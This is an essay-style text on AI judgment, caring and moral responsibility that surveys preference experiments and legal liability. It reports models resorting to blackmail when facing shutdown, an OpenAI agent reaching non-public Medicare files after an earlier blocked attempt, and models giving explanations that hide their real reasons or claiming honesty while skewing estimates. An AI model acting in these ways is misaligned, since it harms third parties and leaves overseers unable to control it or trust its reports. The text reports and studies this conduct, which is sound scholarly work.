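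1. Judgment requires a system to treat the world, and not its own picture of the world, as the authority.
2. A system will do this only if it cares whether its picture is true.
3. It can care only if it is vulnerable to real threats.
4. Current AI systems have nothing at stake.

All four concern the machine. Paul Dumouchel supports the last two in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* (2019). When people know where a chair is, they also want to sit on it or avoid bumping into it, whereas an artificial system has no interest in what it finds out. Dumouchel attributes this to how people currently build such systems, and leaves open whether future ones could differ.

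The second premise is the weakest, because training might teach a system to question impossible inputs without making it care about anything. Current agents have only partly learned to do this, as their trouble with conflicting sources in the AgentAbstain tests showed.

### What people owe to those they judge

Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), begins with the person on the receiving end. She discusses judges, doctors and citizens, who already have duties to particular people. Her main argument runs as follows:

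1. Everyone deserves recognition respect, a term from the philosopher Stephen Darwall for the respect due to people simply as moral agents.
2. When a decision could change someone's life, this respect requires a decision maker who appreciates what is at stake for that person, endorses the decision and bears its moral weight.
3. An AI system cannot do this, because it lacks self-consciousness, emotion and a share in human vulnerability.
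4. So in at least some such cases, people have a moral right to a human decision.

Only the third step concerns the machine, and Susienka offers some support for her conclusion even if that step fails. She argues that a system that could bear moral weight might still lack the obligations that people have to one another. Her argument also doesn't depend on the system making errors, since she assumes that it reaches the same conclusions as human experts.

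She also thinks that handing over decisions harms the people who hand them over. A judge who must impose a harsh sentence herself may start to ask whether the law should demand it. If a court automated its sentencing, each sentence could follow the law exactly, but fewer people might be led to doubt the law. Citizens who hand over decisions lose what the philosopher John Dewey called "effective responsibility", the sense that their own contribution helps shape their society.

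Her complaint that statistical systems judge only "people like me" is less convincing. Doctors estimate how likely a treatment is to help a patient from how it worked for similar patients, and they would serve the patient worse if they ignored that evidence.

A broader reply is that a good decision may not need a decider who cares about the person. Schools often hide pupils' names from examiners so that liking or disliking a pupil cannot affect the marks. Someone whose tax bill is wrong mainly wants it corrected. Susienka concedes that a person who has suffered from biased courts might reasonably prefer an AI judge, and that using AI could sometimes be the best option overall. Her claim is then that something is lost when AI decides, but that other benefits can outweigh the loss. The loss seems greatest where a decision also expresses an attitude towards someone, as a prison sentence does.

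### Three deciders

A judge could apply the law correctly but no longer care about defendants. She may still pass Smith's test, because she wants to be right and would notice if the evidence placed a defendant in two cities at once. But she fails Susienka's, since Susienka holds that a decision of this kind ought not to leave the decider indifferent. A right to a human decision therefore guarantees only a decider who could have shown the respect that is supposed to justify the right, and whom the defendant can blame for withholding it.

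Suppose that a model agrees with a panel of experienced judges in every case anyone has checked. Smith would still expect it to fail when a case is strange enough that the categories it learned no longer fit. Researchers could test this prediction with forged records or a crime that legislators had not anticipated. If the model handled those cases as well as the panel did, it would be hard to say how its lack of caring had made its rulings worse, but Susienka's objection would be just as strong.

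Finally, an agent might refuse a landlord's order to cut off a tenant's heating in January. This looks more like caring than the correct ruling does, but post-training rewards refusals, and the model may be reacting to alarming words. To test this, an experimenter could describe the same harm in bland language, then make a harmless request in alarming language. If the refusals depended on the harm and not the wording, the tenant's welfare would be affecting what the agent did. The moral-weight argument applies to decisions that impose something on a person, so it has little force here. The tenant has no claim that a human should be the one to refuse to harm her.

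### Preferences that fit together

The case of the refusing agent suggests a functional account of caring, like the functional reading of doubt. On this account, an outcome matters to a system if its ranking of that outcome against others is stable and guides what it does. Unlike Smith's account, this one does not require the system to be vulnerable.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such rankings in 18 open-source and five proprietary language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders to estimate how likely the model was to choose one outcome over the other.

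To these choices they fitted a model that gives every outcome x an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x²:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If two outcomes each have a variance of 0.5 and their averages differ by 1, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. A good fit means that one scale of value accounts for all the choices.

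The fit was better for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. Probes could predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

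Some of the rankings were disturbing. By varying the number of lives in each outcome, the researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also seemed to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Coherence alone is weak evidence of caring, however. A library catalogue that sorts books by date never produces a cycle, but nobody thinks it prefers the older ones. The open questions are better evidence because the ranking predicted an answer in a different format, but a model gives up nothing by naming a painting.

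### Whether the rankings survive a change of question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had created the ranking of nationalities. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When a five-point scale let it answer "No preference", it did so for every pair.

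This doesn't show that the first result was noise, since random tie-breaking would not have favoured particular countries. GPT-4o may have a weak tendency that appears only when it has to choose. It may also have learned that equality is the approved answer. Mazeika and colleagues expected the model to deny such a preference if asked outright. But a tendency that disappears whenever the model can decline to choose is unlikely to be something it cares about.

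Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the answers by more than countries typically differ. Answers to moral dilemmas also depend on wording. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examined a claim that reasoning models were more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save several. When the author removed problems in the original prompt, such as its request for advice ("Should I pull the lever?"), GPT-4o chose the sacrifice 99% to 100% of the time, as the reasoning models did.

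The setting a prompt describes may be a bigger problem than its wording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that changing the setting, for example from a news article to a Reddit post, shifted a Llama model's choices about preferred countries far more than paraphrasing the question did. If preferences depend on the role the prompt sets up, they may belong to a model together with its context, as credences seemed to. People also speak differently at work and at home, but they usually care most about the same things in both places.

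### Whether the rankings guide action

In 2026, two teams reproduced the coherent rankings with different outcomes and newer models, then tested whether the rankings affected anything else. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues had five unnamed frontier models rank possible recipients of donations. Rankings from pairwise choices closely matched those the models gave directly, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. In separate sessions, all five models recommended donating to the recipients they preferred, and refused more often to give advice about the others.

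Asking a model which charity it prefers is nearly the same as asking it which one a user should support, so the match between its answers is weak evidence that its ranking guides its actions. When right answers to reading questions would earn money for a named recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear effect. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks with tools.

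In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested effort more directly. They first fitted a preference ranking of outcomes to each of seven models, and these rankings predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers promised each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from the top or the bottom third of its ranking. Other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promise.

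| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make a strong effort against none | 76.8% |
| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could have done better work and that the judges could have recognised it, so neither limit explains the first. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences are not incentives. But equal effort does not always reveal indifference. A good translator works as carefully for clients she dislikes as for those she likes, and a judge in court should take the same care with everyone.

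The harmful causes did lower the quality of the work, although nobody had asked for worse entries. The researchers had chosen causes that post-training had probably taught models to avoid, so the drop in quality may be a milder form of refusal. It may also mean that models respond more to the difference between bad and neutral than to the difference between good and better. In three of the four sets of outcomes, even the low-ranked outcomes involved saving lives.

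In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues offer stronger evidence that something like values can affect a model's work. They asked models for the most accurate possible estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Swapping the sides changed most models' estimates. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and worked down to 36 million, while writing that it was giving an honest answer.

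Betley and colleagues also found, in an exploratory experiment, that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This result conflicts with the null results on effort, perhaps because the transfer itself helped the recipient, whereas an essay could help only if it won a competition. Many of the biases were small, and the researchers inferred some of the values from the same behaviour those values were meant to explain.

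### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for the functional account would be a single preference that passed several tests in the same model. The preference should persist when the question is reworded, when a neutral option is added and when the model is given a different role. It should also predict what the model does when nobody has asked about preferences. Researchers should also find an internal state that underlies the preference. As *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* points out, a probe for liking may detect only the type of task, such as mathematics. A state that represents value should change when the context changes which tasks the model prefers, and steering that state should change the model's choice.

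The model should also have to give something up for what it prefers, which is hard to arrange. People already care about money and time, so an experimenter can ask them to give up either, but giving up points tests a model's preference only if it cares about points. The user's approval could serve instead, since post-training pushes models strongly towards doing what users ask. The giraffe estimates come close to such a test, because the models sacrificed the accuracy the user had requested. But post-training also rewards good conduct, so the result may show only that one trained tendency outweighed another. That wouldn't rule out functional caring, since evolution and upbringing shape human concerns too.

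No current experiment has put a single preference through all these tests. The existing ones support the weaker claim that some models have tendencies resembling values, which sometimes change their answers without instruction. None shows that anything is at stake for the model, which Haugeland and Smith require. GPT-4o's apparent concern for its own wellbeing came from the same kind of forced choice as its ranking of nationalities, so it is weak evidence of a stake. Evidence of a stake would have to show that events can go better or worse for the system itself, and researchers have no agreed test for this in a language model.

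## Whether an AI system can be responsible, and who is if it cannot

An AI system may have nothing at stake in a decision that matters a great deal to someone else. If the decision harms that person, they will want to know who is responsible, and the answer can depend on which meaning of "responsible" is used.

### Cause, duty, blame and liability

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated these meanings with a story about a sea captain. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. On his last voyage he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he insisted that winter storms were responsible. The courts held him legally responsible for his negligence, and he was morally responsible for many deaths.

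The captain had a duty to keep the ship safe because of his role, even before anything went wrong. Causal responsibility doesn't require a mind, so a storm can have it. Legal liability depends on the rules a society adopts, so a shipowner may have to pay for a wreck even if she did nothing wrong. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise.

An AI system can cause harm. If a hospital's infection model gives a sick patient a low score, no alarm sounds and she goes untreated, the score is part of the reason. A legislature could also give a system legal duties, as legislatures have done with companies. The dispute is about whether a system can be morally responsible, and it includes duties that come with a role. A shop that lets an AI agent handle refunds has given it a task, but the agent has a duty only if it is the kind of thing that can have obligations.

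The philosopher David Shoemaker divides moral responsibility into attributability, answerability and accountability, building on a distinction that Gary Watson drew in 1996. Suppose a doctor dismisses a patient's chest pain. Her act is attributable to her if it expresses part of her character, such as contempt for people who complain. She is answerable for it if it reflects a judgement that others can ask her to defend. She is accountable for it if the patient can fairly resent her, demand an apology or want her punished. Shoemaker thinks a psychopath may not be accountable for his cruelty, because he may be unable to see another person's suffering as a reason to stop, but that the cruelty can still be attributable to him.

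### What blame requires

Aristotle held that force and ignorance excuse people, and most later accounts keep both ideas by making control and knowledge conditions of responsibility. A surgeon who has a seizure does not control the cut her hand makes. A doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient with an undetectable allergy does not know that it will hurt the patient. But if the patient's notes list an allergy and the doctor didn't read them, her ignorance is her own fault.

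In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that an agent has the control needed for responsibility only if its act comes from a process that is its own and that responds to reasons. To respond to reasons, the agent must be receptive, recognising a sensible pattern of reasons, including some moral ones. It must also be reactive, so that in at least some situation it would act differently because it had a good reason to. Someone with an extreme compulsion might be receptive but not reactive, seeing every reason to stop and still being unable to.

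A very drunk driver may not meet these conditions when he hits a pedestrian. Fischer and Ravizza trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink, when he met the conditions and could foresee the danger. The same reasoning matters for people who build a system they later cannot control.

### The case against blaming a machine

One argument against holding AI systems responsible is that they lack moral understanding. Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are like the zombies in philosophical thought experiments, which behave like people but feel nothing. In her view, a being that cannot feel pain or pleasure cannot understand what is bad about hurting someone, so it cannot be a moral agent.

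In a 2024 study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, 299 US adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of people on almost every measure, without knowing that any came from a machine. This does little to answer Véliz, because a system could produce such text by imitating thoughtful writers. But her premise is open to question. If moral understanding means recognising that an act would harm someone and treating that as a reason against it, a system might have it without feeling anything. Whether that is enough is the earlier dispute between functional and phenomenal accounts, applied to morality.

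Robert Sparrow argues that an agent can be held responsible only if others could punish it, and that a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished. A developer can retrain or delete a model, but on this view neither is a punishment. Someone could reply that punishment is meant to change behaviour, which retraining does. That reasoning would equally justify recalibrating a faulty thermometer, so it leaves out the idea that a wrongdoer deserves the penalty.

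The last argument is that a model has no lasting self that could answer for what it did. One set of parameters can produce thousands of conversations at once without access to one another, so if an agent defrauds a customer in one, another may have no record of it. The parameters last longer than any conversation, but they produce very different behavior under different instructions. The product's name lasts longer still, but the developer may replace the model behind it every few months. Deb Roy's objection that a model has no continuous future that others could make worse applies to the conversation, the parameters and the product.

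Engineers could solve part of this problem by giving an agent a permanent memory, an identity and a record of its past acts. These would let people find the right system to question, but they would not give the system a reason to care about the consequences.

### Agency without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders try to define moral agency without raising questions about minds. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of detail at which an observer describes it. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

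Floridi and Sanders compare artificial agents with search-and-rescue dogs. A dog that finds a missing child has done something good, but for the dog it was a game, and nobody holds it morally responsible. They call artificial agents "accountable", by which they mean that an agent is the source of good or evil and that people may correct, isolate or delete it. Shoemaker's accountability requires much more. Floridi and Sanders's proposal lets people describe harmful software and decide what to do about it, but leaves open who deserves blame.

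Christian List goes further in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He points out that people already treat companies and states as responsible, though these agents are not human. List and Philip Pettit had earlier explained why a company can have judgements that are not simply those of its members. Suppose three directors agree that their firm should release a product only if both its tests and its safeguards are adequate.

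| | Tests adequate? | Safeguards adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the firm's rule is to vote on each of the two conditions and act on the results, the firm will release the product even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. If the product injures someone, B and C can say they opposed the release, and A can say she cast only one of the three votes. List and Pettit conclude that blaming only individuals may leave some of the responsibility unassigned, so it makes sense to hold the firm responsible too.

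On their account, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, has the understanding and access to evidence it needs to judge its options, and controls which one it takes. Feelings are not among these conditions. List argues that an AI system could in principle meet them. He also suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or someone has agreed to accept liability.

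A company can weigh moral reasons because its directors and employees can. Its shareholders lose money when it is fined, and an executive can lose her job over a scandal. Unlike a company, a current language model has no members through whom it could understand a victim's complaint or feel a penalty. List therefore makes a good case that a responsible agent need not be a single human, but a weaker case that an agent containing no humans could be responsible.

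### How current models compare with the conditions

AI agents have some control in the everyday sense. They choose which tools to use and in what order, and a different choice would have had different effects. The developer and the deployer determine which choices are available by deciding what the surrounding program permits. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the decision-making process be the agent's own is harder to meet. They think people make their ways of deciding their own partly by coming to see themselves as fair targets of praise and blame. A model may write that it accepts blame, but training could produce that sentence whether or not the model sees itself that way.

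The knowledge condition raises fewer problems on the functional reading. A model can usually describe why an act would be harmful, and an agent often has the relevant facts in its context. But the AgentAbstain tests showed that an agent sometimes acts anyway when it has those facts.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models the role of an email agent at a fictional company. In some versions, the models could discover that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Models from several developers often chose blackmail, sometimes after writing in their reasoning that it was unethical. Instructions forbidding such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it.

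In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, these models were receptive to a moral reason but often did not react to it. Since the instructions had some effect, the models were not like someone with an irresistible compulsion. But they may have responded to the instruction itself and not to the wrong it described. An experimenter could separate the two by leaving the rules unchanged and varying only whom the act would hurt. The scenarios were also artificial and left the models few ways to reach their goal, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary work.

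On this evidence, attributability applies to current models in a limited form. A tendency to blackmail, or to shift an estimate in favour of a good cause, belongs to a particular model and helps predict what it will do, though it may hold only for some prompts. The evidence for accountability is much weaker, because nothing so far shows that a model understands the claims its victims have against it or that a sanction would matter to it.

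### Whether an explanation counts as answering

To answer for a decision, in Shoemaker's sense, is to give the considerations on which one acted. Chatbots readily explain their decisions when asked, but several experiments show that their explanations often leave these considerations out.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. This pushed the models towards A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models in 2025 by placing hints in the prompt. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Anthropic researchers also traced in 2025 how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last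 digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard method of adding the units and carrying the one.

People also explain their own choices inaccurately. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked volunteers to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph of the other one. Most did not notice, and many explained a choice they had not made. If giving an inaccurate explanation meant that someone was not answerable, few people would be answerable for their decisions.

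A person who answers for a decision commits to a standard as well as describing the decision's cause. When a doctor says she sent a patient home because his heart trace was normal, her colleagues can point out that she misread it and expect her to read the next one more carefully. A chatbot's explanation may have no effect on its next conversation, and a model that gives way to every objection will withdraw good reasons as readily as bad ones.

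Developers can at least check whether an explanation is accurate. If an agent writes that it refused a refund because the receipt was missing, they can add the receipt and run the case again. If the agent still refuses, the missing receipt was not the whole reason. They can also examine the record of what the agent did and, if they have the model's parameters, its activations. This may give a customer a better account than the agent's own, but the people who investigated would then be answering her, rather than the agent.

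### The responsibility gap

If a model cannot be to blame, there may be no person to blame either. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that keep learning while in use create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. Neither the makers nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will have learned by the time it acts, so he concluded that it would be unjust to blame either of them.

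Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If its programmers warned that it might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. The commanding officer ordered the mission, but the more freely the aircraft chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame him for the attack. Nobody can punish the aircraft itself. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths in it.

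Together they suggest the following argument:

1. Nobody can fairly blame the machine.
2. Its makers and users neither foresaw the act nor controlled it, so nobody can fairly blame them for it.
3. The act nevertheless seems to call for blame, as the killing of surrendering soldiers does.
4. So blame can be fitting although no one meets the conditions for it.

### Whether the machine is really beyond blame

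In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard rejects this conclusion. He thinks people see a responsibility gap only if they treat responsibility as one fixed relation. People respond to harm in several ways, and some of these could apply to a machine. A harmful tendency may be attributable to it, engineers can build it to explain its outputs, and its operators can correct or restrict it.

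This undermines the idea that a machine falls outside every practice of responsibility, but it helps the soldiers' families less. According to the argument, resentment is a fitting response for them. Grounding the aircraft might prevent another attack, but it would not give them anyone to resent. Tigard's reply works best for attributability and is least convincing for accountability, where Sparrow placed the problem.

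### Taking a known risk

The second premise runs together two things that makers might fail to foresee. They may not foresee a particular act but still know that acts of that kind will happen. Suppose an agent seriously oversteps its instructions once in ten million runs. If the runs are independent and q is the chance per run, the chance of at least one such act in n runs is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

That is about 10% for a million runs, 63% for ten million and over 99.99% for a hundred million. A developer who plans a hundred million runs can be almost certain that at least one will go wrong, even though she can't predict which. If she could have limited the damage with little effort and didn't, she is to blame for that decision, as the driver was for drinking. But, like a careful driver, she may have to repair the harm without deserving blame if she took every reasonable precaution and the benefits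 justified the remaining risk.

Recent work on AI agents suggests that a developer's ignorance and lack of control are partly choices. An employer whose employee knows more about the work than she does can offer incentives, monitor him and sue him if he cheats. Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that these remedies may fail with AI agents that act very fast, at great scale and for reasons nobody can interpret. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that show which agent acted, real-time monitoring, and logs of what the agent did. A developer who could have used such measures cannot easily use ignorance as a defence.

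### Whether blame is fitting at all

The third premise might also be false. If lightning kills a walker, her family will grieve, but they will have nobody to blame and no reason to think anyone should be to blame. Some harms caused by carefully built systems might likewise be nobody's fault. John Danaher warned in 2016 that people may still want to punish someone when nobody is to blame, which he called a retribution gap, and that they might punish an innocent person as a result.

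Blame is also not the only response that people want. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the debate has treated four problems as one:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody has enough knowledge, intention or control to deserve blame.
- A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot understand a system well enough to explain its actions to those it affects.
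- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from institutions that use such a system.
- An active responsibility gap exists when the people who design or use a system are not aware of their duties to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them.

Filling one responsibility gap need not fill the others. A company could pay compensation for an accident that nobody can explain. Engineers could also fully explain an accident without having had a duty to prevent it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole arrangement of people and machines so that it responds to relevant human reasons and at least one person involved understands both what the system can do and her own responsibility for it.

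### An agent on the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an agent about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. According to the company's account, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was experimental and internal, lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and was supposed to answer from published statistics. The agent instead opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

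Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The dates below are Australian, and the last two columns are an interpretation of that record.

| Date | Event | Who knew | Who had control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opened the files | Apparently no person | OpenAI over the agent, the government over the portal |
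| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | OpenAI | OpenAI over whether to tell Australia |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public | OpenAI; nobody at the agency had read the email | OpenAI over whom it told and how |
| 11 to 15 September | Agency staff read the email and confirmed the weakness | OpenAI and the agency's staff | The agency over repairs and internal warnings |
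| 19 September | The news reached the prime minister's office | Senior officials too | The government over telling the public |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's disclosure | The public | OpenAI and the government over what to change |

The agent had the most direct influence on the events of 19 June. According to Information Age, it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body that morning. It seems to have treated that failure as an obstacle to its task rather than a reason to stop. This would be a serious fault in a human researcher, but in the agent it is evidence of a tendency. By August, there was probably little left to examine except the record of the run.

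OpenAI had chosen the task, the safeguards and the amount of monitoring, and it defended itself by denying intent. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that "our models took actions we did not intend". The company's later apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), says that its models had accessed the websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Both statements present the models as the actors. They address the suspicion that OpenAI meant to break into the portal, but not whether it was careless.

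Much of that depends on what OpenAI's staff had reason to expect in June. The company's agents did not break into the technology firm Hugging Face until July, so staff could not yet have learned from that incident. But Lynch and colleagues had tested models from OpenAI and other companies a year earlier, and had shown that agents could break rules to reach a goal. The number of runs also made it likely that rare behaviour would occur. Information Age reports that the company's later review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At the rate supposed above, one serious violation in ten million runs, a billion runs would include about a hundred. There is a good case, then, that OpenAI took a foreseeable kind of risk, even if nobody there could have predicted the visit to Medicare. It is harder to judge whether its precautions were reasonable at the time.

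### The month of silence

From 12 August there was no gap of the kind Matthias described, because OpenAI's staff knew what had happened and could have told the Australian government that day. They took another 29 days to do so. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts". The need to check the findings was a reason to call them provisional, but not a good reason to withhold them while a government portal might still be open to others.

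Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes him as saying "Our response here was not good enough", and that it is better to inform people even when the information is partial. Kwon was answering in the full sense, because he gave a reason, accepted that it was inadequate, and committed the company to a different standard.

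OpenAI's first account was not entirely reliable either. According to Information Age, the company said in its September email that a review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. A later statement, relayed by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The company may have learned more in the meantime, but an agency deciding how urgently to act would have wanted to know that the model had retrieved credentials.

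The Australian government also had duties, since it ran the portal. Its systems did not detect the intrusion, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and another week passed before the warning reached the prime minister's office. These are failures in a duty of role, but smaller than OpenAI's, because the agency could hardly have expected a developer to report an intrusion by its own agent through a mailbox for the public.

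### What has followed

Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the parliamentary committee questioned Kwon. Nobody demanded an apology from the agent. People trying to assign blame in this case treated the company as a responsible agent, the status that List's proposal would give to a machine.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC reports that, the week before the hearing, this had let OpenAI notify the government of New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours. The alarm detected that hack but did not prevent it. Still, in Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, the active responsibility gap has narrowed, because staff now have the means to notice a breach and an instruction to report it.

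On 24 September the government began a review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). In its *Terms of Reference*, PM&C described the breach as a non-public model's "mis-aligned activity" and asked, among other things, whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations by late November. It plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaking security rules or failing to report incidents quickly. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged that notification was still at their discretion. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

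Public accountability remains incomplete. OpenAI has explained itself in writing and in person, but the government has not published the full review. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

No court has decided whether anyone broke the law. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation, so nobody had tested whether OpenAI committed an offence. Existing criminal law may be hard to apply to such cases if it requires proof that a person intended the intrusion.

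One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct that the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company had planned or foreseen the particular act. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should be no room for the argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". His comparison with a gun implies that whoever handled it carelessly is to blame, which is also the known-risk reply to Matthias and Sparrow.

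## What developers and deployers answer for in law

Burke wanted to stop companies from claiming that nobody knew the computer was dangerous. California has already ruled out a similar excuse in civil suits for compensation. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which began as a bill called AB 316, has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The section doesn't rule out that software can act autonomously, and it doesn't address whether software has a mind.

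### The defence that California ruled out

The section covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. This includes chatbots and most decision models. The law firm Baker Botts points out that the rule applies to the whole supply chain, from the company that trained a model to the business that put it on a website, even if that business cannot see how the model works.

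Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, replied that claimants would still have to prove every part of their case. Amendments in September 2025, which the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) describes as a clarification, state that a defendant may still contest causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was at fault. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0.

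The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used the barred defence successfully, and Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have rejected it anyway. No court appears to have applied the section in a published ruling. The section may affect contracts first, since a business that can't blame the software has more reason to settle in advance which of its suppliers will pay.

### A worked example

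Suppose a hardware chain in California puts a chatbot on its website. One company developed the underlying model. A second modified it for shops and removed a safety filter to make it faster. A customer asks how to clean a drain, and the chatbot recommends mixing two products that together give off a toxic gas. She spends a week in hospital and sues all three companies for negligence.

None of them can plead that the chatbot came up with the recipe by itself. The developer can show that its model refuses such requests when the filter is on. The chain would struggle to argue that it had no reason to expect dangerous advice, because a New Zealand supermarket's recipe bot made news in 2023 by suggesting a drink that would have produced chlorine gas. All three can point out that the bottles carried a warning.

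Suppose the jury awards $100,000 for medical bills and lost pay and $200,000 for pain and suffering. Under California's negligence rules, each defendant at fault may have to pay the full $100,000, minus the customer's share of the fault. Each defendant owes only the part of the $200,000 that matches its own share of the fault.

| | Share of fault | Pain and suffering | Bills and lost pay |
|---|---|---|---|
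| Company that removed the filter | 50% | Owes $100,000 | Liable for up to $90,000 |
| Hardware chain | 30% | Owes $60,000 | Liable for up to $90,000 |
| Model developer | 10% | Owes $20,000 | Liable for up to $90,000 |
| Customer | 10% | Bears $20,000 | Bears $10,000 |

She can collect the $90,000 for her financial loss from whichever company has the money, but only once. She can also collect $180,000 for pain and suffering. If the jury could assign 60% of the fault to the chatbot and only 30% to the three companies together, the companies would owe only $60,000 for pain and suffering. She could not collect the chatbot's $120,000 share, because a chatbot has no money.

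A lawyer might still try to reach that result by arguing that the chatbot is an "entity", because the section's last clause allows evidence about the fault of any other "person or entity". A court would probably reject this argument, since it would restore the defence that the section abolishes.

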